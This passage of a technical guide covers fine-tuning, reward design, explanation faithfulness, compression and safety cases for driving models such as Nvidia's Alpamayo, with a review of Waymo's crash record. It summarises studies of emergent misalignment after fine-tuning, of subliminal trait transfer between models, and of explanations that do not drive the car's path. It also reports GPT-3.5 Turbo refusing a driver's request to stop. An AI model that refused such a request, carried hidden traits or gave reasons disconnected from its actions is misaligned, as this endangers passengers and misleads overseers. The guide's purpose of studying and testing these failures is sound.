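Test scores are just as easy to confuse. Nvidia's driving simulator, AlpaSim, scores a model by how many kilometres it drives between incidents such as leaving the road. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model's description page, reports a score of 0.81 on 910 scenes. A later Nvidia article reports 1.37 on 913 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The three extra scenes can hardly explain the difference, but it may arise because Nvidia also has a version of the score that counts only close encounters for which the car was to blame. A score of 1.1 for the taxi company's fine-tuned model would look like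 an improvement on the first figure but a decline from the second.

The description page is for a model with about 10 billion weights, but it also repeats several improvements that Nvidia measured on a model with 0.5 billion for its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The page still has a note beside them: "TODO: update the number when have 10B model."

A file hash, or checksum, avoids the confusion over names. The latest download on Nvidia's page is a compressed file of 9.94 GB, while the weights of the same model are about 21 GB according to Nvidia's training guide. The two files have different hashes even if people use the same name for both.

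To test a retrained Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, engineers need its weights and access to a separate model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B. The simulator uses Cosmos-Reason2-8B to rebuild the tokenizer, which cuts the input into pieces the retrained model can process. If the Cosmos-Reason2-8B files changed, the same weights could receive different inputs, so the company has to keep a fixed version of those files as well as the weights.

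### Preparing driving data

To teach Alpamayo-R1 to explain its driving, Nvidia labelled 700,000 video segments with a decision and its causes. Nvidia's paper describes a procedure meant to stop labels from citing causes that appear only later in the video. The procedure splits each video at a key moment, which for a sudden event is usually half a second before the car starts to react. The annotator first watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists possible causes. Then the annotator watches the next six seconds, picks the car's decision from a fixed set of options and writes a reason using only the causes already listed.

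Without this separation, an annotator who had seen the whole video might write that the car slowed for a child who stepped out three seconds later. A model trained on such labels would learn to mention children who aren't in its input.

People checked only about a tenth of the data. Large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest, and GPT-5 also graded the labels by answering true-or-false questions about them. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 was partly grading its own work, so its 92% agreement with human graders is more reassuring than that score.

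When Alpamayo 2 Super labels recordings, it normally uses the path the car went on to take. If a recording lacks that path, Nvidia suggests having the model predict one and treating the prediction as the actual path, so the label explains a manoeuvre the car did not make. A company that uses this option should mark those labels so that it can remove them later.

It also needs to know which recordings it trained on and which it kept for testing. Nvidia tested Alpamayo-R1 on recordings from regions it had left out of training. For Alpamayo 1.5, it lists LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, among the training data and reports a LingoQA test score of 74.2. Nvidia does not say on its page whether it trained the model on a different part of the set.

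### Fine-tuning for paths and explanations

*Alpamayo-R1* describes how fine-tuning turns a model that produces text into one that produces paths. Nvidia writes a path's 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures as 128 special tokens at the end of the text, and the model learns to predict them as it would predict words. The action expert learns to produce the smooth path that the car will follow. Nvidia then trains the model on the labelled explanations and the paths together.

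Training with explanations improved the paths, at least in a small model with 0.5 billion weights. When the model was given a route to follow, its average error over six seconds was 0.834 metres after training on paths alone and 0.794 metres after training with explanations. In difficult scenes, the error fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. These figures count only the best of six attempts.

In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road 11% of the time, down from 17%. Nvidia also reports 25% fewer close encounters with other road users, but this was a fall from 4% to 3%, or about one scene. The margins of error on those two figures were 3 and 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

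Training settings can matter as much as the data. When Nvidia trained on 100,000 video segments for the full number of steps, the model memorised too much of its training data and its error was 1.111 metres. Stopping early reduced the error to 1.016 metres. To repeat either result, an engineer would need to know the stopping point as well as the data.

Some models also score well without relying much on their cameras, perhaps because a car's recent speed and direction are good predictors of where it will go. In *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the images only slightly worsened the planning of several existing models that predict future scenes. Engineers can run the same test on their own model in an afternoon. If the model's error hardly rises without images, it has learned to continue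 the car's motion and may not change course when a child steps into the road.

### Skills that fine-tuning weakens

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by comparing four driving models with the general models they came from or shared a language component with. The test used 7,285 questions about real street scenes. Some were about which objects were affecting the car, and others were about what would have happened if, for example, the light had been red.

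All four customised models did worse than their general counterparts. The losses ranged from 2.3 percentage points for OpenREAD to 33.7 points for Alpamayo 1.5, which answered 36.9% correctly, against 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2. Yet Alpamayo 1.5 predicted the car's actual path better than Cosmos-Reason-2, with an average error of 1.31 metres against 1.79, so a company that measured only the path would have seen an improvement.

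Part of Alpamayo's loss probably came from failing to answer in the required form, as well as from misunderstanding scenes. It scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, and Chembu and colleagues counted answers they could not parse as wrong. Whatever the cause, a labeller or critic that no longer answers questions properly is of little use.

The researchers attribute the differences between models mainly to how each developer designed its rewards. OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA use the same general model, but UniDrive-VLA lost 11 points. Models lost the least when their rewards graded answers separately from the path. Four pairs are too few to settle this, but they suggest that the loss is partly avoidable. So does Qwen-Drive-1.0, which kept nearly all its general knowledge.

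Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, even when the new data seem unrelated to safety. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. Nobody appears to have published the same test for driving data, and ordinary driving recordings contain nothing like deliberately flawed code. But a company that fine-tunes a cabin assistant on its own conversations should repeat the developer's safety tests afterwards.

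### Rewards in simulation

Reinforcement learning lets a fine-tuned model improve on its own attempts. For each scene, Nvidia's method samples several outputs and gives each a reward, r. The advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the group's average. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model helps to preserve what it had already learned.

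What the model learns then depends on what the reward measures. *Alpamayo-R1* reports four versions of a model with 0.5 billion weights. Another AI model graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and simple rules checked whether each explanation matched the path.

| Training | Average path error | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
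| Reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for explanations and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Rewards for explanations, matching and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good explanations, its explanations improved but its driving followed them less often. Rewarding driving that matched the explanations corrected this but did little for safety. Close encounters fell substantially only when Nvidia penalised unsafe paths directly.

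For Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia publishes a training recipe in which the model drives through simulated scenes and its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. The suggested first reward gives 1 for progress, −10 for a collision and −5 for leaving the road, with a small penalty for departing from the recorded path. Nvidia calls this "intentionally simple" and advises adding terms once engineers see how the model fails.

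If progress is scored from 0 to 1 in each scene, a more aggressive model might gain 0.2 in progress but cause one extra collision in every 100 scenes. The collisions would lower its average reward by only 0.1, so its average reward would still rise by 0.1. The recipe also doesn't penalise passing a pedestrian with 10 centimetres to spare. Wang and colleagues' reward also penalises small clearances and short times to collision, which discourages near misses.

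The simulator also affects the result. In the tests for *Alpamayo-R1*, other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. In *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, Nvidia announced simulated traffic that reacts to the car. A model could learn to drive differently with each kind of traffic, so the record should include the traffic model and the list of scenes.

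The recipe also converts the weights into a training format before the run and back into a driving format afterwards. Each conversion creates a new file that needs its own hash.

### Does the stated reason produce the path?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a model's explanation included a planned move to the left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) labelled 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They judged 50 explanations to be false, unsafe or illogical, then checked whether the path matched the stated manoeuvre in the other 100.

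| Model | Test | Path agreed with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, a research model | Left or right (Manalu and colleagues) | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Left or right (Manalu and colleagues) | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Left or right (Manalu and colleagues) | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Stated manoeuvre (Yu and colleagues) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Both Alpamayo models performed at about chance level on the left-or-right test. That test may be too harsh, because it considers only where the path ends. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still finishes further to the right. Yu and colleagues warn that a bend can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, and a person judging the manoeuvre can allow for the road. Even on the more lenient test, a quarter of the sound explanations did not describe the path.

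According to Manalu and colleagues, the published Alpamayo-R1 weights were fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Nvidia's 83% figure therefore doesn't apply to the model people downloaded.

Agreement also doesn't show that the explanation caused the path, since both might come from the same earlier processing. To test this, Manalu and colleagues changed the decision in the explanations and had the model produce a path from the altered text. Alpamayo 1.5's path moved 0.64 metres further on average than after a harmless rewording. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres. The explanation had some influence on the path, but much less than the images did. AutoVLA, despite its high agreement, was affected more by losing the text than by a change in its meaning.

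*VLADriveBench* (2026) reports a similar split. It found that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations influence its path, although the two often disagree, and that the explanations of ORION, another research model, agree with its path but don't cause it. Chembu and colleagues found no influence in Alpamayo 1.5, but they tested only one scene, so the two larger studies deserve more weight.

An engineer therefore can't read an explanation as an account of why the car braked. A mismatch between the explanation and the car's path can still be a useful warning. In the 100 cases where Yu and colleagues judged the explanation sound, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match it were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Their best automatic monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches, but it often raised false alarms and wouldn't be expected to catch an unsafe path that matched its explanation.

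More training does not necessarily make a model's explanation match its path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 Alpamayo outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The path often improved while the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then rewarded explanations that fitted the scene, had steps that followed from one another and matched the path. This training scored 18% higher on their measure of faithfulness than training for path accuracy alone, and 4% higher than an existing method that rewards only a match between explanation and path.

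### What the student inherits

Nvidia suggests training a student on the teacher's outputs or on its features, the internal signals the teacher produces while processing a scene. In both cases, success means closely matching the teacher, so copying a dangerous habit from the teacher doesn't lower the student's score. Engineers have to compare both models with human driving or an independent safety measure to find such a habit.

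They can also filter the teacher's outputs before training the student on them. In Yu and colleagues' sample, only 74 of 150 outputs had a sound explanation and a path that matched it. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so the share in ordinary traffic could be quite different. If the student learns only paths, a false explanation does it no direct harm, so the company should concentrate on removing unsafe paths, including those with convincing explanations.

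Filtering the training data may not catch everything that changes a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers never mentioned owls. The effect largely disappeared when the model that wrote the numbers and the model trained on them came from different base models.

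It is not known whether driving habits can pass between models this way. If they can, the risk is greatest for a student made from the teacher's own weights or from the same base model. Starting from a different base model would reduce the risk, but the student would still copy any fault visible in the teacher's paths.

### Compressing for the car's chip

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Eight bits allow 256 different values, while four bits allow only 16. If the weights in one part of the model lie between −1 and 1, 16 evenly spaced values are about 0.13 apart, and rounding can move a weight by almost 0.07.

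Compressing a model may barely change its average scores, because most scenes have one clearly best path. The danger is in close decisions, such as when the full model gives braking a probability of 51% and continuing 49%, because a small rounding error can reverse their order. Engineers should find the scenes where the full and compressed planners choose different paths and examine them one by one. Nvidia's page for Alpamayo 1.5 offers a compressed file but does not list separate scores for it.

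Developers may also be tempted to remove the written explanation to make the model faster. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce each path, including 70 to write the explanation, while a version that produces only the path takes 29. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 2.1 metres in the 70 milliseconds saved. Nvidia measured these times on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, so they would need to be measured again on a car's computer.

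Leaving out the explanation can also change the driving. Manalu and colleagues compared the effects of deleting the explanation and rewording it. Deleting it moved Alpamayo 1.5's path hardly any further than rewording did, but moved Alpamayo-R1's an extra 0.22 metres and AutoVLA's up to an extra 0.67 metres. A planner with its explanations removed is therefore a new version that needs testing, even if its weights are the same.

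### Why a polite model can still be a dangerous driver

General safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a weapon, but a driving mistake usually involves no such request. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo 1.5 proposed moving left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. The proposal contains no offensive or forbidden words and is dangerous only because of the oncoming car.

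Of the 50 explanations that Yu and colleagues rejected, 43 made claims about the scene that the images did not support. The model was weakest where it had to judge lanes and gaps, with only 16 of 42 explanations sound for lane changes and 3 of 8 for giving way. Teaching the model to refuse more requests would not improve these judgements.

Refusals can also be dangerous, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a driver's request to stop. If a planner refuses for two seconds at 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres on its last plan, which doesn't reflect anything that has happened since. The runtime check should therefore handle a refusal like any other missing path, before the old plan becomes unsafe.

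A refusal on a server is easier to miss. A general-purpose labeller might refuse to describe a crash with injured people, leaving the clip unlabelled. If the company's software drops unlabelled clips without reporting it, the student model is trained on fewer crashes. Counting refusals by type of scene would reveal the gap.

### The minimum record

In the driverless-taxi project, each entry gives the hash of the files that went into a step and the hash of the file that came out. An investigator can then trace the planner in any taxi back to the base model. The company keeps the files as well as the hashes, because repeating a training run with the same settings may not produce identical weights.

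Under the project's contract, the driving-software company keeps this record and the carmaker approves it. The record also includes the results of the acceptance tests that determine whether the planner is good enough for the road.

| Item | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Base version and file hash | Full name, source and download date; a hash for every file, including the tokenizer |
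| Data versions | Lists of training and test clips; labelling model and instructions; share checked by people; refusals by scene type |
| Training settings | Code version, starting weights, learning rate, number of steps, stopping rule and random seeds |
| Reward definition | The reward file with all its weights; versions of the simulator and traffic model; list of scenes |
| Teacher version | Hash of the fine-tuned teacher; whether the student copied outputs or internal signals; filters applied |
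| Compression settings | Bits per weight, parts left uncompressed, and versions of the chip and its software |
| Evaluation results | The same tests on the base model, teacher, student and compressed student, where each can run them; results by scene type, including earlier skills |
| Approver | Name, company and date; hash of the approved planner; known faults accepted, with reasons |

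## Testing the customised model and arguing that it is safe

A company with a complete record of how it customised the model can trace every planner in its fleet, but the record doesn't show how well those planners drive. The company has to test them, then use the results to make a safety argument that other people can check.

### The order of the tests

In the invented driverless-taxi project, the company first lists hazards, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. It then turns each hazard into a requirement specific enough that a test could show the planner failing it. "Drive carefully near parked cars" is too vague.

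Suppose the company wants fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and allows hidden children to account for a tenth of that, or one per billion miles. It estimates that a child steps out in front of a taxi once in 100,000 miles, and that a late reaction would be fatal one time in ten. The planner may then react too late in at most one encounter in 1,000:

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000,000

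A real company would have to estimate the same quantities, often from poor data. If children stepped out ten times as often, the planner could fail at most once in 10,000 encounters.

Engineers next test the model alone on recorded scenes. They then run it in closed-loop simulation, in which the model's path moves the simulated car and so changes what its cameras show next. Versions that pass go to a test track with dummies, then to public roads with a safety driver. The release starts with a few taxis on a few streets in daylight. The company adds cars, areas and hours only while incidents stay below a limit it set beforehand.

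This order puts cheap, harmless tests before expensive, dangerous ones. When the planner fails on the track, engineers add the scene to the simulation tests, so that a later version with the same fault fails in simulation before it reaches the track. But if they also train the planner on that scene, they need new scenes to test whether what it learned applies more generally.

### What the four standards ask for

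The table applies the four main standards to these steps. The last column gives the gap that remains in practice when the company can't inspect the base model's training data.

| Standard | Hazards and requirements | Tests and evidence | Gap for a base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults; written safety requirements | Tests of each software unit and of the whole; a justification for reused components | How to justify a component without seeing how its developer made it |
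| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, because performance falls short | Tests in known dangerous scenes; a search for unknown ones | Which scenes were missing from the training data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI system | Evidence about the data, the model and the finished system | How to assess data that another company holds |
| UL 4600 | Safety claims about the whole product | An argument and evidence for the claims, covering flawed data and simulators | How much substitute evidence is enough |

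Several standards can apply within one car. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models, while ISO 26262 still covers components without AI, even those inside an AI system. In the taxi project, the planner would therefore fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and a runtime check written as ordinary software under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 matters for both, since the check, like the planner, can perform poorly without being broken.

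According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the AI system's requirements from sources such as the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the system may receive, and weaknesses found in operation. The taxi company can derive these requirements without knowing how Nvidia trained the base model. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also includes assessments of data quality in the evidence that a machine-learning safety case needs, but the company can assess only its own recordings.

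*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a different weakness in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this is not the case for Level 3 systems. Such rates are hard to set. In the hidden-child calculation, the answer of one in 1,000 depends on two estimates that could each be wrong by a factor of ten. ISO also says that the document doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so engineers have to design their own tests for a vision-language-action model.

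UL 4600 comes closest to addressing the base-model problem. An extract on GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, mentions the effects of incomplete or biased training data and of inaccurate simulation models. But UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a company could address every item and still have an unsafe taxi.

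### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

In an open-loop test, engineers show the model a recorded scene and measure how far its proposed path is from the path the recorded car took. The next image comes from the recording regardless of what the model proposed, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

A planner that steers one degree too far left at 30 mph drifts 23 centimetres sideways every second. In an open-loop test, each prediction starts again from the recorded car's correct position, so the error stays small. In a closed-loop test, the car would be 1.4 metres off course after six seconds, and its cameras would show a view that rarely appears in recordings of good driving.

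An open-loop score can also penalise better driving. If the recorded driver passed a school at 25 mph and the planner chooses 15 mph, the planner's error goes up.

Scores on the two kinds of test can also change by different amounts. When Nvidia trained the small Alpamayo-R1 model with explanations, its open-loop error in difficult scenes fell by 13%, and it left the road in simulation about a third less often. An engineer couldn't have predicted the second figure from the first.

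Engineers can use open-loop tests to discard bad versions with few resources. They need closed-loop tests to choose between two good versions, such as the Alpamayo models whose path errors differed by half a centimetre.

### Thirty spoken commands and an incomplete argument

Feakins and colleagues ran the experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to stop as part of an attempt to build a safety argument for a language model that controls a car. They used Talk2Drive, open-source software for directing a car by voice. A program called Whisper turns the driver's speech into text. A language model reads the text along with instructions for the scenario, and its answer selects a short script that operates the vehicle.

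The researchers spoke 30 commands to each model, ten each for a motorway, an intersection and a car park. They compared each script with the one that a simple keyword rule would have chosen.

| Model | Same script as the keyword rule | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 63% | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
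| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |

Agreement with the keyword rule doesn't mean a model was right. For "Please speed up", the rule and all four models chose a lane change to the left.

Some errors began in speech transcription, before the command reached the language model. When a researcher said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the speech recognition model Whisper produced an empty transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. For "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes", Gemini received only the word "you" and chose to stop, which happened to be correct. A test that checked only the final action would have missed this transcription error.

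Feakins and colleagues present their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that divides a claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. Their top claim concerns the safety of the voice-controlled feature in a particular vehicle. Below it, they examine one dangerous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes. The model may not do what the driver intends, which ISO/PAS 8800 treats under "value alignment", or it may answer too late, which they place under ISO 21448.

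The value-alignment branch needs evidence from three stages: choosing the model, evaluating it and adding safeguards. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests methods including adversarial and robustness tests, an ethical framework, written values and reward modelling. A customer with hosted access can run the tests and write instructions for the model. The developer usually does the reward modelling, which changes the model through further training.

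The researchers could not complete either branch. Most of the models were too slow, their choices of script were inconsistent, and it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. The incomplete diagram is still useful because it shows engineers which evidence is missing.

The experiment has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Thirty commands can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The researchers spoke the commands again for each model, so the models received different transcripts. Their argument analyses only delayed steering, which doesn't include their most striking example, the refusal to stop.

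They conclude that models which reason in writing before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. This conclusion is too broad, because it rests on Gemini's results and on a test of a related Gemini model, which they abandoned because the model was too slow. By contrast, Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation in 70 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

### Safety-case patterns from SimLingo

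A car that takes instructions has to refuse some of them. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed RAISE, a method for arguing that the car refuses the right ones. They applied it to SimLingo, a research vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

RAISE starts with an ordinary hazard analysis. The researchers listed five functions that SimLingo should perform, such as interpreting camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. For each situation, they worked out what could happen if a function failed, then rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.

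They added "safe events" to the usual analysis to describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. Without these, a car could satisfy the safety case by rejecting every instruction, including a passenger's request to stop.

The researchers used the results to write two reusable templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Each template divides its main claim by situation, because an instruction such as "Reverse" is harmless in an empty driveway but dangerous with a pedestrian behind the car. Engineers fill in the details for their own vehicle.

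In the finished example, the top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The example limits this claim to SimLingo driving in CARLA with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Little of the argument would therefore carry over to a real street, where children follow friends across the road and run after balls rather than moving at random.

The paper shows how to build a safety argument but gives no figures for how many dangerous instructions SimLingo rejected. The procedure also looks for evidence in the system's own documentation, so a developer could support its claims with its own descriptions. The two templates concern instructions, but a planner can misjudge a scene even when nobody has given it one. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues plan to cover ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicting sensor information and other driving systems.

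The taxi company could use both templates for passengers' requests. It would still need a separate argument for ordinary driving.

### A safety case for the taxi project

The taxi company's top claim is that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The table divides the supporting evidence between the general model, the adapted model and the complete system.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Could only the model developer supply it? |
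|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Its training data covered the relevant road users and conditions | Description of the data and the filters applied | **Yes** |
| General model | Its training data did not include the company's test scenes | Comparison of digital fingerprints | **Yes** |
| General model | The company knows about faults that other users reported privately | The developer's fault reports | **Yes** |
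| General model | The developer's published scores are representative | Complete test records, including unpublished results | **Yes** |
| Adapted model | Customisation did not remove needed skills | The same tests on the base model, teacher and student | No |
| Adapted model | The planner reacts to hidden children in time | Closed-loop and track tests | No |
| Adapted model | Its answers arrive in time | Delays measured on the car's computer, including the longest | No |
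| Complete system | The simulator predicts real driving | The same scenes in simulation and on a track | No |
| Complete system | The runtime check stops dangerous paths | Tests with deliberately bad paths | No |
| Complete system | The taxis perform as expected on the road | Logs from each stage of the release | No |

The company can do without some of the developer's evidence. If it records new test scenes after downloading the base model, they can't have been in that model's training data. It can also run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's scores.

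A missing description of the training data is harder to make up for. The company can test many types of road user separately, but only the types it thinks of. Nothing can replace private fault reports. The safety case should state both gaps, and the company can respond by restricting the taxis to conditions it has tested heavily, at speeds where a late reaction does less harm.

### Why 300 million miles

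Suppose a vehicle has fatal crashes at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

P = e^(−rn)

If that probability is below 5%, a rate as high as r is hard to reconcile with a perfect record. Setting P to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so at 95% confidence the highest rate compatible with the record is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, the company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

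A hundred taxis that each drive 200 miles a day would need 41 years to cover the required distance of about 300 million miles. One fatal crash in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two would raise it to about 630 million.

The same formula applies to small experiments. A model that refuses none of 30 commands could still refuse almost one in ten.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but taxis move to new cities and companies replace their software. If that assumption is applied strictly, the miles driven by an old planner don't count towards a new one's record. Road mileage therefore can't be the main evidence before release, and companies have to use methods that need fewer miles.

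### Simulation, near misses and human drivers

Simulation saves miles by leaving out the uneventful ones. The hidden-child requirement allows one late reaction in 1,000 encounters. To show that it meets this requirement, the planner has to get through about 3,000 encounters without reacting late. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, that would take 300 million miles on the road, whereas a simulator could run all 3,000 encounters overnight.

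The saving is real only if the simulated children are varied and realistic. Three thousand slightly different copies of one scene provide much less evidence than 3,000 different encounters. The company also has to know how often such encounters happen on real roads. It can't simulate a hazard nobody has thought of.

Engineers can test the simulator by running the same scenes on a track and comparing when the planner first brakes and how much room it leaves. If the simulated taxi stops 2 metres from the dummy and the real one stops half a metre away, the simulator makes the planner look too safe. Engineers should choose these scenes after they finish adjusting the simulator. Otherwise, the comparison may show only that the simulator fits the scenes used to adjust it. A track test also can't show whether simulated children run and hesitate as real ones do, so engineers need recordings from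 streets to check that. Comparisons with track tests and street recordings matter even more when the planner and simulator share a base model, as at Waymo.

Waymo has also used simulation to replay fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. If the reconstructions are accurate, this is good evidence about the errors humans make, but replaying human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

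Near misses can also provide evidence sooner, because they happen far more often than fatal crashes. If a company could rely on there being one fatal crash for every 10,000 near misses, it could estimate the fatal crash rate from a few hundred thousand miles. But that ratio can differ between drivers. In Waymo's comparison, about one in 18 of human drivers' injury crashes causes a serious or fatal injury, compared with about one in 60 of Waymo's. A conversion based on human crashes would therefore make Waymo look more dangerous than it is, and could make another system look safer than it is.

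Comparison with human drivers helps for a similar reason. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in the areas where it operates. A fleet that had one such crash in its first 2 million miles could show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was below 2.4 per million. The comparison assumes that both groups drive on similar roads and that researchers count their crashes in the same way. It also provides little evidence about fatal crashes.

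### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has the strongest public evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Based on its published rates, they had 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 180 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%.

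Waymo had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, presumably including the one in Santa Monica, against an expected 93. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury against an expected 169.

Waymo had no crash with a serious or fatal injury in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so by the rule of 3/n its rate there is probably below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. It also had none in Atlanta, which it lists as a 100% reduction, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. The upper limit for Atlanta is therefore 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far without such a crash.

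The comparison depends partly on judgement. Waymo adjusts its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, used a different approach and also found a large reduction. The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

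Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which carried out the study, reports large differences between cities in its summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

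Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two figures measure different kinds of crash over different periods. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Both approaches are reasonable, but a company could pick whichever made it look better, so it should choose its method before it sees the results.

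Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can hide unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. For example, a count of injury crashes doesn't include a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

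Waymo acknowledges that the record doesn't yet show whether it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At least one fatal crash has involved its cars. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts, and the figure of 300 million miles without a failure no longer applies to the company.

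The results also cover neither motorways nor snow. They combine many software versions, so they can't show that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones were on average. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new version is ready.

Waymo's crash rates show still less about other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Another company cannot rely on Waymo's record just by using a related base model. The crash rates are for a complete service with lidar, detailed maps, a validation layer and remote staff, and nobody has published how much any one part contributes. If another company put a Gemini model in a car with only cameras, Waymo's 271 million miles would be weak evidence about that car's safety.

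### Specifying and testing the runtime check

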